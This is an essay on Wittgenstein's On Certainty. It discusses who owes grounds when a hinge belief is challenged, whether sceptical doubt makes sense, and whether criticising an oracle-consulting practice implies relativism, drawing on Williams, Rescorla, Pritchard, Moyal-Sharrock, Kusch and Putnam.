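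### Who owes grounds to whom

A doubter whose question is declined can object that people who make claims ought to be able to support them. Whether he is right depends on when a speaker must give grounds for a claim. Cintora (2011) reviews and contrasts two conceptions of this obligation that the philosopher Michael Williams distinguishes.

On the prior-grounding conception, a person is justified in a belief only if she already has grounds for it. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is then asking for grounds she must already have, so he need not explain why he asks. He can ask the same about each ground she gives. She must keep giving grounds forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something she can't support. Philosophers call this the Agrippan trilemma, and Williams thinks it gets its force from the prior-grounding conception.

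On the default-and-challenge conception, which Williams prefers, she is entitled to her belief from the start. She loses the entitlement only if someone gives her a specific reason to doubt the belief, so a bare "How do you know?" does not oblige her to justify it. Janvid (2010), discussing Williams, explains that the burden of proof sometimes falls on the person who wants to raise the doubt. Janvid adds that a belief with default status need not be objectively certain and can lose that status.

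Wittgenstein writes that "one doubts on specific grounds" (§458), and his examples illustrate this. If a man is asked whether he has ever been in China and says he doesn't know, Wittgenstein thinks one would ask *him* for a reason. Was he ever near the Chinese border, or were his parents there around the time of his birth (§333)? Similarly, if a pupil would not accept that a certain mountain is older than anyone can remember, Wittgenstein thinks we would call his suspicion groundless (§322).

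The mountain example also shows how little a pupil needs to oblige the teacher to answer. Suppose the pupil says, "I've read that a volcano came up in a Mexican cornfield in 1943. Could ours have done that?" The teacher should answer, perhaps by pointing to the kind of rock the mountain is made of or getting out an old map. The pupil doubts the same thing as before, but he now has a reason, which suggests what to look for.

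Robert Brandom builds the same idea into his account of assertion, which Wanderer describes in *Brandom's Challenges*. A person who asserts something permits others to repeat it on her authority. In return, she takes on a responsibility to show that she is entitled to the claim if someone appropriately challenges it. She can do this by asserting something from which the claim follows, or by referring the challenger to the person she heard it from. She can also challenge the challenge, since it may be inappropriate. Brandom suggests that the simplest arrangement would be for challenges to be assertions incompatible with the original claim. The pupil could not then just ask about the earth. He would have to assert something that ruled out its having existed in 1666, and he would owe grounds for that assertion.

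Wanderer separates challenges in this narrow sense from requests for reasons. Someone who requests reasons does not imply that there is any reason to doubt the claim, and the speaker may perhaps ignore him. She can't ignore a challenge, which does imply this, because silence counts as rejecting it and damages her claim as much as a poor defence would. A speaker who wants to decline therefore does well to find out which of the two she has heard, because she has to reject a challenge openly and preferably say why.

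The default-and-challenge conception may show that a speaker who declines a bare question is not being careless, but it does not show that her hinge has adequate grounds. *Unterwegs zu einer Erkenntnistheorie nach dem Skeptizismus* (2003), a German discussion of Williams, explains that he has two notions of justification. One concerns whether a person is careful and critical enough in forming and keeping her beliefs, and the other whether the belief itself has adequate grounds. A sceptic may say that he was asking about the grounds.

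Some views of this family have trouble with a questioner who never gives up. Adam Leite ties having a justified belief to being able to justify it responsibly, and hopes this will deal with the persistent questioner. Perrine, in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, argues that it does not.

### Is it always a failing to decline?

In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), Michael Rescorla describes Brandom, Williams and Leite as dialectical foundationalists because they hold that, for some assertions, a challenge alone does not oblige the speaker to give a defence. Against them, he defends a broadly egalitarian view, on which a speaker must defend any proposition she has asserted when someone challenges it, and should withdraw the assertion if she can't or won't.

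Rescorla's rule applies only to what people assert. The history teacher asserted that the fire began in 1666, but not that there was an earth at the time. He would have asserted that only if he had answered the boy with "I know there was". So even an egalitarian has a reason to agree with §498, since "I know" adds an assertion that the speaker must then defend, while "Rubbish!" does not. But the boy can still press his challenge by questioning every piece of evidence for the date of the fire, which the teacher did assert.

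Rescorla's rule also applies to a particular activity, in which people assess propositions by exchanging arguments and counter-arguments. A history lesson is only partly that kind of activity, so the teacher, who has thirty children to teach, doesn't break the rule by declining to debate.

Even if he did break the rule, it would not follow that he was wrong to believe in the earth's past. Rescorla, like Pryor, distinguishes being justified in a belief from justifying it to someone else. He accepts that a speaker may be unable to satisfy a questioner who never stops, and regards this as an unfortunate fact about some questioners. On Rescorla's view, declining to answer is a dialectical failing when a speaker has asserted her hinge in a discussion meant to assess it. If she says "Rubbish!" in a seminar on scepticism, she leaves the sceptic ahead in the argument, though she may be right that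 she has hands.

Rescorla illustrates this kind of advantage with a story. After a concert, a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay demonstrating why one cannot play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did play it from memory. After a moment, the man said, "You're lying." Rescorla agrees that the man is ridiculous, but thinks he has a temporary advantage because Steuermann must now show that he can play it from memory.

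Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, points out that Steuermann could sit down and play. Bronner rejects Rescorla's assumption that one can defend an assertion only by asserting something else. If I say that my pocket watch is broken and you ask why you should believe me, I can take it out and show you. You can't then ask what justifies the watch, because a watch can't be true or false. A speaker should therefore see whether she can show her questioner something before she refuses to answer.

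This seldom works with hinges. Bronner admits that a questioner may accept what he sees and ask why it is relevant, and that showing him more things will not stop such questions. The idealist can see Moore's hand as well as anyone, and he asks this kind of question.

### Strawson's case for neglecting the sceptic

P. F. Strawson declines the sceptic's question because he thinks the doubts behind it are idle, not because of who owes what. In *Scepticism and Naturalism* (1985), he describes the sceptic as questioning the adequacy of our grounds rather than denying our beliefs. The sceptic challenges us to show that his doubts are unjustified, and Strawson follows David Hume's advice to neglect them. He holds that nature has given us our belief in physical objects and that no argument could remove it. An argument for the belief would be just as idle, since nobody was argued into holding it.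 In the *Foreword to P.F. Strawson's Scepticism and Naturalism*, he says that it is misguided to combat these doubts by rational argument because they concern the framework of all human thought and enquiry.

In *The Naturalistic Response to Scepticism*, Weintraub considers two ways of using our inability to doubt certain beliefs to answer the sceptic, and finds neither plausible. The first is that a belief is justified because our psychology compels us to hold it. The second is that natural beliefs set the limits within which we may legitimately use reason, and the sceptic oversteps them. The first certainly fails, since a man may be unable to help believing that his neighbours are plotting against him, and that doesn't justify his belief. But Strawson can recommend ignoring the sceptic without claiming that our inability to doubt justifies us. His point can be that neither side will change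 anyone's mind about physical objects, so arguing that they exist is useless. This is a reason not to join the debate, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question about the grounds for our beliefs.

Millican (2025) also denies that Hume resolves scepticism about induction or the external world by appealing to nature in the way Strawson describes. If Millican is right, Strawson loses Hume's support, but his advice does not depend on it.

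A more serious limitation is that the advice applies to few hinges. Perhaps nobody can stop believing in physical objects or expecting the future to resemble the past. But people can stop believing that no one has been on the moon, and the king who thinks the world began with him has never believed that the earth is older than he is. Argument or instruction might change his mind, so it isn't idle to try.

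### The dogmatist and the schoolmaster

One danger of refusal is that a dogmatist can use the same words. Peter Klein, whom Bronner cites, objects that dialectical foundationalism allows people to insist dogmatically on a disputed premise. For example, a sect leader might teach that the world will end next June. When a member asks how he arrived at the date, he could reply, "Rubbish! That is beyond doubt, and you have given me no reason to doubt it."

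The best reply is that the word gives him no right to decline the question unless the circumstances already do. A useful test is whether anyone could investigate the question by means that it doesn't also call into doubt. The boy could investigate whether Pepys made a mistake, but not whether the earth existed. The member's question is like the one about Pepys, because her leader presumably got the date from a text or a calculation, and she can check either. If she adds that he also predicted the world would end last June, she has a specific reason for doubt, and the default-and-challenge conception requires him to answer it. He also can't say that her doubt makes no difference if his followers are selling their houses.

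The king is harder to deal with, because he relies on his belief whenever he judges anything about the past. He takes every old document to have come into being with him. If Moore asks how he knows that there was nothing before his birth, the king can say "Rubbish!" as sincerely as the history teacher, and the question about means of checking will not distinguish them. A rule saying which commitments really have default status would help. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examines rules that assign the burden according to the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it, or the consequences, and concludes that none of them helps. Wittgenstein says that there would have to be a rule declaring doubt unreasonable here, "but there isn't such a rule, either" (§452). A refusal is therefore no evidence for the hinge it protects, and a hearer who does not share the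 hinge learns from it only that the speaker holds it.

The other worry is that the teacher's refusal may succeed only because his authority forces the boy to give way. The teacher can say "Do as I tell you" because he is in charge of the lesson and can send the boy out of the room. A woman who said it to a colleague at lunch would be rude, and the colleague would have no reason to obey.

Authority matters in the classroom because the boy can't yet tell a good historical question from a bad one. Wittgenstein himself accepted an enormous amount on human authority, and later found that his own experience confirmed some of it and disconfirmed some (§161). But adults who already know how to ask historical questions don't need a superior to stop them from asking a bad one. A chess player doesn't have to be the better player to remind an opponent that rooks don't move diagonally. The woman at lunch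 can also answer the question with one of her own. "How do you know the earth existed before you were born?" asks her colleague. "What makes you think it might not have?" "Nothing in particular. I just wondered how you knew." "Then I don't think I need to prove it. If you come across anything that counts against it, tell me." She has claimed no authority over him, and he could have said the same to her.

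This will satisfy a colleague who shares her ways of settling questions. The king does not share them, so he has no reason to accept her reminder, and she holds no office that would oblige him to. Some of the worry remains in the classroom too, because the teacher decides which questions are out of order, and he may sometimes dismiss the one about the volcano along with the one about the earth. The boy is in a poor position to notice the mistake. It helps if he knows that he may come back with a reason, but a child who has often heard "Stop interrupting me" may no longer look for one.

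## Explaining why the doubt makes no sense

The history teacher told the boy that his doubts made no sense but did not explain why. A speaker with more time can try to show that the words of the challenge express no doubt that anyone could answer. In doing so, she neither says that she knows her hinge nor offers grounds for it. Wittgenstein thinks the idealist needs this kind of reply. The idealist claims to have a further doubt behind the practical one, and Wittgenstein says that this doubt has to be shown "in a different way" to be an illusion (§19).

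### Four steps

Wittgenstein never sets the explanation out in order, but his remarks contain four steps.

The speaker begins by asking what the doubt would be like. According to §24, someone who asks what right he has not to doubt the existence of his hands overlooks that a doubt about existence only works in a language-game. We would first have to ask what such a doubt would be like, and we don't understand this straight off. An ordinary doubt is easy to describe. If a woman peering into a dark shop window doesn't know whether she sees a hand or a glove, a friend can tell her to look closer, and being able to make sure in some such way is an essential part of the game (§3). In §255, which Moyal-Sharrock quotes in *Restoring certainty*, a man says he doubts the existence of his hands and keeps looking at them from all sides to make sure it isn't "all done by mirrors". Wittgenstein says we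 would not be sure whether to call that doubting.

Next she asks what a mistake would be. If Moore held up his hand and said "Of course I may be wrong about this", Wittgenstein thinks we would not understand him and would ask what it would be like to discover the mistake (§32, compare §17). He suggests that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, so that we can fit it into what the person knows aright (§74). A woman who thinks it is Monday because she forgot the bank holiday has made a mistake in this sense. But if a friend suddenly imagined he had lived for years in a town where he never had, Wittgenstein would call this a mental disturbance (§71).

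He also holds that, as we pass from a distant planet to our own hands, a mistake at some point becomes inconceivable, not merely less probable. Otherwise, he argues, we could conceive of being wrong in every statement we ever make about physical objects (§54), which he compares with having miscalculated in all our calculations (§55). This argument will not persuade the idealist, who does find it conceivable that all our statements about physical objects are wrong.

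In the third step, the speaker points out that the challenger relies on things that his doubt would also take away. Someone who is certain of no fact can't be certain what his words mean either (§114), and someone who tried to doubt everything "would not get as far as doubting anything" (§115). Wittgenstein asks why, if he doubts whether this is his hand, he should not also doubt the meaning of these words (§456). If his memory deceives him here, it can deceive him everywhere, including about what he takes his words to mean (§506). He adds in §507: "If this deceives me, what does 'deceive' mean any more?" In the fourth step, the speaker concludes that the challenger has uttered an English sentence in the form of a question without expressing a doubt.

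The third step has a gap, which Wittgenstein notices. In §519 he says that people can follow an order such as "Bring me a book" only if some empirical judgement is beyond doubt, but that it seems impossible to say of any individual judgement that it must be beyond doubt. So a man might doubt that he has hands and keep all his other beliefs. The step works only if his reason for this doubt is equally a reason to doubt his memory and his words. The possibility that he is dreaming may be such a reason, but having bandages on is not.

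### A conversation with the idealist

"What right have I not to doubt that my hands exist?" asks the idealist.

"I don't know yet what you'd be doing if you doubted it," the speaker says. "Would you feel for them before you picked up your cup?"

"No, I'd pick it up just as you do. I don't mean that sort of doubt."

"Then suppose you're wrong about your hands. What has happened? If you had woken up in hospital after an explosion, I could understand it. A nurse would take off the bandages, and you'd say, 'So I was wrong.'"

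"There might be no nurse either. I might be dreaming all of it."

"When would you say 'So I was wrong', then?"

"Perhaps never. People make mistakes that nobody finds out about."

"They do. A clerk adds up a column wrongly and puts it away in a drawer. But he could have found the mistake by adding the column up again. You're telling me that doing so would be part of the dream."

"Yes, and it could still be true that I have no hands."

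"What do you mean by 'hands'? You learned the word from people who held up their hands and took hold of yours. If you may be dreaming that you have hands, you may also be dreaming that you learned the word."

"No, I know what I mean by it. It's only the hands that I doubt."

"So you trust your memory of a word, but not your own hand. Why do you trust the memory more?"

He thinks about it. "Because I can't ask my question without it."

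"Then you do hold something fast because you need it, not because you've checked it. I treat having hands in more or less the same way."

She has done better than Moore, who could only repeat his assurance. The idealist asked what entitles anyone not to doubt, and now he himself declines to doubt something without having grounds for doing so. But she has hardly shown that what he said was meaningless. His best answer was "Perhaps never". Baumann, in his review of *The Illusion of Doubt*, points out that a person can be wrong without being able to detect it, and the clerk is a counterexample only if one already believes that every mistake must be discoverable by somebody.

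The idealist also had some reason to treat his words differently from his hands, because he thinks he could mean something by his words even if there were no world outside him. Genia Schönbaumsfeld denies this, using Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language for his own experiences that only he could understand. Baumann wonders whether someone might still have private thoughts without a private language. The speaker would need much more philosophy to rule this out, and the idealist did not accept that philosophy when he asked his question.

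### The therapeutic version

Philosophers have developed the explanation in three ways. The therapeutic version stays closest to the dialogue, in which the speaker mostly asks the idealist what he means. It is meant to help the idealist see for himself that he fails to say what he wants to say.

Conant (2005), in *Stanley Cavell's Wittgenstein*, explains how Cavell does this. The sceptic's words may mean what a good dictionary says they mean, but he has lost what *he* means by them here and now. He does not notice because the sentence still sounds like a sentence. Cavell calls this hallucinating what one means. His example is a green jar of pencils on his desk, out of his view. Nobody would say "He knows there is a green jar on the desk" without a special reason, such as someone having just asked him for a pencil. Cavell argues that even if the sentence is true, that is no reason to say it,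 and that we don't understand what the speaker means until we understand the point of saying it.

According to Conant, Cavell puts the sceptic in a dilemma. If the sceptic examines a claim that someone has actually made, for instance that there is a goldfinch in the garden, he may show that she can't tell a goldfinch from other birds. But this shows only that she doesn't know about the goldfinch, not that she knows nothing. If he instead examines a claim that nobody has actually made, such as that one knows there is a hand here, he finds out nothing about the claims people do make. He may say that he is using "know" in a special philosophical sense, but then he hasn't contradicted anyone who says in the ordinary sense that she knows. The sceptic feels that he has made a discovery only because he moves between the two cases without settling on either.

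On Conant's reading of Cavell, the sceptic's words express no thought until some use of them supplies one. Conant complains that Michael Williams and Marie McGinn attribute a weaker view to Cavell, that the sceptic has a perfectly good thought, perhaps even a true one, which he can't properly assert in his situation. On that view, the idealist could keep his doubt and merely stop voicing it.

In §451 Wittgenstein raises a worry about arguments of this type. He withdraws his objection to Moore that "That is a tree" has no determinate meaning in isolation, because one can make the meaning more definite by adding that the thing is a real tree and not an imitation. The idealist can make his question more definite in the same way. Conant could reply with §461, where a patient tells his doctor that the thing that looks like a hand isn't just a superb imitation but really is a hand, and then describes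 his injury. The patient could hardly be more definite, but the doctor still can't tell what he means.

A therapist of this kind depends on her patient's agreement. If the idealist listens to all the examples and still says that he knows quite well what he means, she can offer him another example but no proof.

### The theoretical version, and Pritchard's distinction

In the theoretical version, the speaker allows that the sceptic's words make sense, at least for the sake of argument, and looks for an assumption behind them that nobody has to accept. Schönbaumsfeld's book *The Illusion of Doubt* (2016) belongs partly here, although she concludes that the sceptic has no genuine position. She traces radical scepticism to a Cartesian picture, on which a person has the same grounds for believing that she has hands whether she sees them or is the victim of a perfect illusion. Nobody who accepts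 this picture can escape the sceptical problem, so Schönbaumsfeld thinks it is useless to answer the sceptic directly and that one must undermine his assumptions. In her alternative, a person who sees her hands has a reason that guarantees they are there, while a person under an illusion only seems to have one. Baumann objects that she offers no independent argument for reasons of this sort.

Michael Williams, whose *Unnatural Doubts* (1991) Pritchard discusses in Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, thinks the sceptic assumes that beliefs about how things look to us are more basic than beliefs about the world, simply because of their subject matter. The sceptic therefore wants us to justify the second kind by the first. Williams thinks one belief is more basic than another only within a particular inquiry. For example, a psychologist studying an illusion takes the lines on her screen for granted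 and uses them to find out how things look to her subject. So if the sceptic asks a speaker to justify her beliefs about the world by starting from her experiences, she can ask him why she should start there.

Williams holds that the inquiry determines what one may take for granted, so he allows that the sceptic can have an inquiry too. He accepts that knowledge of the world is impossible under the conditions of philosophical reflection. Pritchard thinks this concession is unnecessary. On his view, the sceptic wants to evaluate all our beliefs at once, which is incoherent, so there is no sceptical inquiry with rules of its own. He also thinks the hinge metaphor misled Williams, because one can rehang a door but cannot change one's hinges by taking up a different subject.

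Pritchard distinguishes two ways of dealing with a sceptical problem. He presents the problem as a paradox made up of three claims:

- We have a lot of everyday knowledge.
- We can't know that sceptical hypotheses are false.
- If we competently deduce something from what we know and believe it for that reason, we know it too (the closure principle).

Each claim seems right, but together they conflict. If I know that I have hands, I can deduce that I am not a handless brain in a vat, and then I should know this as well. To *override* the problem is to accept that the conflict is real and argue that we should give up one of the claims despite its appeal. Philosophers who reject the closure principle usually do this. To *undercut* the problem is to show that there was never a conflict, because dubious theory had been mistaken for common sense. Pritchard's own reply undercuts the problem. On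 his view, hinge commitments do not rest on reasons, so nobody acquires one by deducing it, and the closure principle does not apply to them.

A person who presents the paradox need not doubt anything. If the speaker asks him what his doubt would be like in practice, he can answer that he has none and that nobody could live with one, and then ask her which of the three claims is wrong. The first of the four steps therefore doesn't work against him. She needs a diagnosis of the paradox, and the theoretical version is the best suited of the three to giving one.

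### The transcendental version and Stroud's objection

A transcendental argument starts from something the opponent can't give up and works back to what that requires. In Moyal-Sharrock's short version, doubting requires meaningful speech, which requires grammar in Wittgenstein's broad sense. She counts "There exist people other than myself" as part of grammar, because without it nobody could say that there are twenty of us in this room. The sceptic therefore depends on such certainties even to formulate his doubt. Unlike the therapeutic version, this argument, if it works, doesn't require the idealist's cooperation, because he has already supplied the premise by speaking.

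The best-known objection comes from Barry Stroud's 1968 article "Transcendental Arguments". Suppose that we can't speak, and so can't doubt, unless we take it for granted that there are other people. Stroud says the sceptic can always reply that we need only *believe* there are other people, or that it need only look to us as if there were. It doesn't follow that there are any. To get from what we must believe to what is true, we have to add the verification principle, the principle that a sentence makes sense only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who accepts that principle can use it to refute the sceptic directly, without the transcendental argument.

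The idealist in the dialogue came close to this objection when he said that he trusted his word because he couldn't ask his question without it. That reason concerns what he needs, not what is true. Wittgenstein seems to accept the point in §155, where he says that in certain circumstances a man can't make a mistake, and adds in brackets that this doesn't rule out his saying something false. §114 is also about what a person must be *certain* of.

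Moyal-Sharrock has an answer to Stroud's objection that most other philosophers lack, because she holds that hinges are neither true nor false. On her view there is no further question whether they are true as well as indispensable. Like the comparison with chess, this answer suits the multiplication table better than the age of the earth, because people who follow the same rules for dating documents could surely all be wrong about the earth's age. Stroud's objection stands for a hinge like the one about the earth's age, and the speaker can say only that the doubter relies on it too. That is worth telling someone who thinks he has no commitments, but it doesn't show that the hinge is true.

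### "It isn't nonsense to me"

Wittgenstein himself is not satisfied with merely calling such claims nonsense. He argues in §§35–36 that "There are physical objects" is nonsense because "physical object" is a logical concept, like "colour". One says "A is a physical object" only to someone who hasn't yet learned what "A" means or what a physical object is. But in §37 he asks whether calling the sentence nonsense adequately answers the idealist's scepticism or the realist's assurances, since to them it is not nonsense. He thinks it would be an answer to say that they are trying to express something that can't be expressed like that. One can show that the attempt misfires, but "that isn't the end of the matter". He compares the idealist to a critic who is right to find fault with a picture but at first puts the fault in the wrong place and needs help to find the right one.

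So the speaker should then ask what is bothering the idealist. The idealist may have noticed that she can't support everything she believes, and that her certainty about her hands doesn't rest on evidence the way her belief about the train does. If so, she can agree with him and tell him he put this badly when he said he might have no hands. Or he may have no such point in mind.

*Topics in Analytic Philosophy*, a set of course slides on the book, has Moore or the sceptic reply that all this applies only to ordinary doubt and that philosophical doubt is different. Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein and Schönbaumsfeld about ordinary doubt but denies that they have ruled out a philosophical kind, and he warns that both sides risk begging the question. Cavell's dilemma lets the speaker answer that if philosophical doubt really is different, the idealist must explain why it should count against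 what she ordinarily says. He can perhaps argue that he is only applying her own standards more strictly than she does. Pritchard and Williams deny this, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are right.

A speaker who proves that a doubt makes no sense can no longer claim to know the thing doubted. Wittgenstein imagines sitting at a sick man's bedside and looking into his face, and says that it makes no sense there either to ask "Do I know that a sick man is lying here?" or to assert that one knows it (§10). If Moore's "I know" means that there is no such thing as a doubt in this case, it follows that "I know" makes no sense either (§58). The speaker therefore can't conclude that she was right about the external world, because if the idealist has said nothing, she says nothing by contradicting him. She can still say "I have two hands" to a glove-maker, because the words have a use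 there.

### Is there a certainty left to defend?

Schönbaumsfeld and Moyal-Sharrock agree that radical scepticism is incoherent, but they disagree about what the speaker still holds fast if neither the doubt nor the assurance makes sense. Schönbaumsfeld thinks it is a mistake to call hinges certainties at all. As Moyal-Sharrock reports her argument, if my sitting down on a chair showed my "objective certainty" that there was a chair, then some other action ought to show objective *un*certainty, and none does. Nor do I have an attitude towards my hands in ordinary circumstances; I just use them. Schönbaumsfeld also dislikes Wittgenstein's phrase "the groundlessness of our believing", because it suggests that there could or should have been grounds.

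Moyal-Sharrock answers each point. The opposite of a hinge certainty is nonsense or madness, not uncertainty, and we would worry about the health of a person who earnestly said in a crowded room that he wasn't sure anyone else was there. An attitude need not be a thought. Wittgenstein describes taking hold of a towel without having doubts (§510), and says that perfect certainty is only a matter of people's attitude (§404). He uses the word "groundlessness" because philosophers have always assumed that there were grounds, and he wants to tell them that there are none to look for. She has, however, dropped the expression "objective certainty" in favour of "hinge certainty". Schönbaumsfeld (2020) replied to her in the same symposium, in *Response to critics (Ranalli, Williams, Moyal-Sharrock)*.

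Moyal-Sharrock has the better case about Wittgenstein's wording, since Wittgenstein writes that the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty (§115). Schönbaumsfeld's warning is still useful in conversation. If a speaker tells the idealist that she is *certain* she has hands, she seems to be answering a question about how sure she is, and he will want to know what makes her so sure. Schönbaumsfeld would have her say instead that the question of how sure she is doesn't come up. But if someone asks whether she might change her mind, she will need a word to say that she won't, and "certain" is the usual one.

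### Which hinges suit the reply

The explanation is strongest where the challenger can't state his challenge, or think of a test for it, without relying on the hinge. For example, he needs meaningful words to ask whether all his words have lost their meaning, and he needs his memory to check whether it has ever been right. Elementary arithmetic is similar, because if someone rejects 12 × 12 = 144, we wonder what he means by "12".

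A doubt about one's hands makes sense only in some circumstances. The speaker can use all four steps against a man who thinks he may be dreaming everything. But Pritchard allows the doubt to someone who wakes up in hospital after an explosion. Her doubt makes sense because the rest of what she believes stays in place. Wittgenstein makes a related comparison in §613. If the water over the gas froze, he would be astonished, but would assume some unknown factor and perhaps leave the matter to physicists. By contrast, a doubt whether the person opposite him was a friend he had known for years would seem to "drag everything with it".

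Gomułka (2021), in *Wittgenstein's On certainty and rational argumentation*, objects to the reply more generally. He distinguishes hinges from criteria of meaning, whose negations are unintelligible. Following Hans-Johann Glock, he holds that the negation of a hinge is meaningful. He concludes that we can doubt a hinge, because we can understand what it would be to reject it. He also notes that Wittgenstein lets hinges turn back into ordinary empirical claims (§96), which would be hard to explain if their negations had been meaningless.

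He is right about the negations, but his conclusion does not follow immediately. A speaker can understand the sentence "I have no hands" and still be unable to say what doubting that she has hands would involve as she sits and types. Moyal-Sharrock complains that philosophers too readily treat what they can imagine as a real possibility. To get from an intelligible negation to a doubt, the challenger has to add circumstances in which the doubt would make a difference.

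We can often understand someone who denies a historical hinge. Moore understands the king's belief that the world began with him, and people could understand the denial of Wittgenstein's remark that no one had been on the moon long before the remark became false. Wittgenstein says only that we should feel "intellectually very distant" from people who told us that one gets to the moon without knowing how (§108). According to Baumann, Schönbaumsfeld treats apparent deep disagreements as differences of meaning, not opinion. If that were true of Moore and the king, the king would have no opposing belief for Moore to convert him from.

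The reply works worst for moral hinges. Gomułka's examples include that all people are equal on a certain fundamental level, and that animal suffering has a moral value comparable to human suffering. The speaker opens by asking what the doubt would be like in practice, and here that question has a plain answer. Someone who doubts that people are equal may pay his servants less, or beat them. He can describe what he rejects without relying on it.

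Gomułka suggests that doubts about such hinges can arise from what Wittgenstein calls primitive reactions. For example, a man who grew up believing that servants count for less may flinch when he sees his father strike one. He has then begun to doubt one of his own hinges, and if his father told him that the doubt made no sense, he would be right not to believe him.

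## Combat: judging a rival practice by one's own standards

Someone who consults an oracle about when to plant can easily say what doubting the weather forecast is like in practice, a kind of question the idealist struggled to answer. He ignores the forecast and plants when the oracle tells him to. A visitor can't object that his doubt takes away the meaning of his own words, because he still trusts his eyes, his neighbours and his memory of what the oracle said last year. She also can't leave him to his doubt because it makes no difference, since he may lose the crop.

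The sceptic asks whether anyone has good grounds for anything, but lives much as everyone else does. The oracle's client, by contrast, has his own grounds and acts on them. If the visitor criticises him by her own standards, she is, in Wittgenstein's term, combating his language-game.

### The argument of §§608–611

Kusch, in *When Paul Met Ludwig* (2017), traces the argument back to §602, where Wittgenstein begins to worry about our trust in physics. Most of us know only a little physics, take nearly all of it on other people's word, and could not challenge a physicist's result. Wittgenstein replies in §608 that going by physics is still just what we call having a good ground.

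The people in §609 who consult an oracle don't call this wrong, so when we tell them it is, we are judging them by a standard they do not accept. This shows that our criticism comes from our own practice, but not that the criticism is mistaken, though readers often take it to show that too.

In §610 Wittgenstein asks whether we are right to combat the oracle. This can be read as two questions, whether the oracle is a bad guide and whether we ought to fight it, and the answers may differ. A nurse may be right that a dying man's charm won't cure him and still be wrong to take it away. Wittgenstein answers neither question. A slogan on our side, such as "Science works", may well be true, but it won't persuade anyone who didn't already agree with it. In §611, if the two sides really are irreconcilable, they end up condemning each other.

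### What combat can consist of

Suppose a village oracle has declared a well clean, and a visiting doctor thinks it isn't. The doctor might respond in several ways, some more likely to succeed than others.

She can say that the oracle is wrong. The villagers then know that she disagrees and won't drink the water. But this is a bare assertion, and they can ask how she knows, as the idealist asked Moore.

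She can give reasons that count only for people who share her standards, such as the number of bacteria in a sample. A villager who has never heard of bacteria learns from this only that she believes in them. Her reasons may still matter to a colleague, or to a villager who went to school in the city. She should also want, for her own sake, to be sure that she has reasons.

She can point to a failure that the villagers recognise too. According to the oracle, the well was clean, but eleven people who drank from it are ill. The villagers consulted the oracle to avoid falling ill, so something has gone wrong by their own standards. They now have to account for the failure, though they may explain it away.

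The doctor can also abuse the villagers. Bambrough's *Fools and Heretics* (1990) takes its title from §611 and pairs it with George Orwell's remark that the Catholic and the Communist both assume an opponent cannot be "both honest and intelligent". They think an opponent who isn't a fool secretly sees the truth and resists it out of selfishness. A critic who believes this has no reason to listen to anything the opponent says. If the doctor thinks the villagers are fools, she won't ask which families drank from the well and stayed healthy, though the answer might show that something else is making people ill.

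Hilary Putnam, in his Gifford lecture *Wittgenstein on Reference and Relativism*, detects distaste in Wittgenstein's phrases about slogans and about fools and heretics. He thinks Wittgenstein wants us to consider when we should combat another practice at all. If we treat every unfamiliar practice as a stupid version of one of ours, we will fight constantly and fail to see what others are doing. Even when we fight, we needn't shout "Fool!" This is a conjecture about tone, but it fits Wittgenstein's notes on the anthropologist James Frazer, in which he objects to treating magic as failed science.

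### The relativist reading

Paul Boghossian, in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), reads §§609–612 as committed to relativism about what justifies a belief. Kusch's chapter *Wittgenstein's On Certainty and Relativism* (2016) sets out what speaks for this reading. We criticise the oracle from inside our own language-game, Wittgenstein mentions only slogans in support of doing so, and the two sides end up calling each other names. In §612 reasons run out as well. Boghossian thinks that the remarks gesture towards a general argument, which runs as follows in Kusch's later paper:

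1. We meet people whose system for deciding what to believe differs from ours in at least one fundamental principle.
2. We then have to justify our own system.
3. We have nothing to justify it with except that system.
4. Nobody may justify a way of reasoning by using that same way of reasoning.

It follows that we can't justify our system. The relativist concludes that there are no absolute facts about what justifies what, because if there were, we could in principle have justified beliefs about them.

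Boghossian himself rejects this conclusion. He holds that a thinker may use the system she finds herself with before she has justified it, and that she needs to justify it only if a rival system has achieved enough to make her legitimately doubt it. This resembles the default-and-challenge conception of grounds, applied to whole systems instead of single claims.

Kusch thinks that Wittgenstein would reject steps 2 and 4, though not by claiming an entitlement. When we hear of people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, we feel no need to justify physics, and we use it to dismiss the oracle. On this reading, the remarks describe how naturally we reject people who deny our science, and how much our science rests on trust. In the 2016 chapter, Kusch had found "strong relativistic sentiments" in the same remarks, but also more than one voice.

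The later reading is closer to the text, since Wittgenstein never says in these remarks that we owe the oracle's clients a justification. But as Kusch admits, the relativist can still reply that even if we can't help dismissing the oracle, this shows only that we can't live as relativists about physics, not that relativism is false. Michael Williams made the same complaint about Strawson's advice to neglect the sceptic.

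Putnam's answer is more direct. He recalls that these remarks dismayed him at first because they sounded so relativist. §609 alone leaves it unclear whether Wittgenstein counts himself among those who call the oracle wrong, but in §612 he says that *he* would combat the other man. Putnam sees no reason to doubt that Wittgenstein would believe what he said in combating him. In §605, Wittgenstein takes it for granted that a verdict based on ordeal by fire is absurd.

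A relativist may want to reword the criticism so that "The oracle is unreliable" means only that this is true in our language-game. Putnam replies that these are two different statements. A man who says "I am eating dinner" is talking about his dinner, but if he says that this is true in his language-game, he is commenting on the game from outside it. The relativist was supposed to have learned from Wittgenstein that there is no such outside position.

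Putnam also discusses Anscombe's story that she once asked Wittgenstein whether he would try to talk a friend out of believing in faith healing. Wittgenstein said that he would, but that he didn't know why. Saul Kripke cited this to Putnam as clear evidence of relativism. Putnam thinks Wittgenstein knew that penicillin works better than faith healing against bacterial pneumonia, but also knew that it would be useless to say so to someone who did not accept it. This explanation is plausible, though it would fit better if Wittgenstein had said he didn't know how to talk the friend out of it.

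### Does criticism from within have authority outside?

The relativist reading depends on the inference that, because we criticise the oracle from within our own practice, our criticism has no authority outside that practice.

The inference does work for some criticisms. A football referee would have no authority to penalise a rugby player for picking up the ball, since handling it is an offence only under the rules of football. The doctor, by contrast, uses microbiology to find out about the well, but her claim is about the well itself, and the water will make people ill whether or not they accept microbiology. So the inference holds only where a thing is wrong merely by the critic's own rules.

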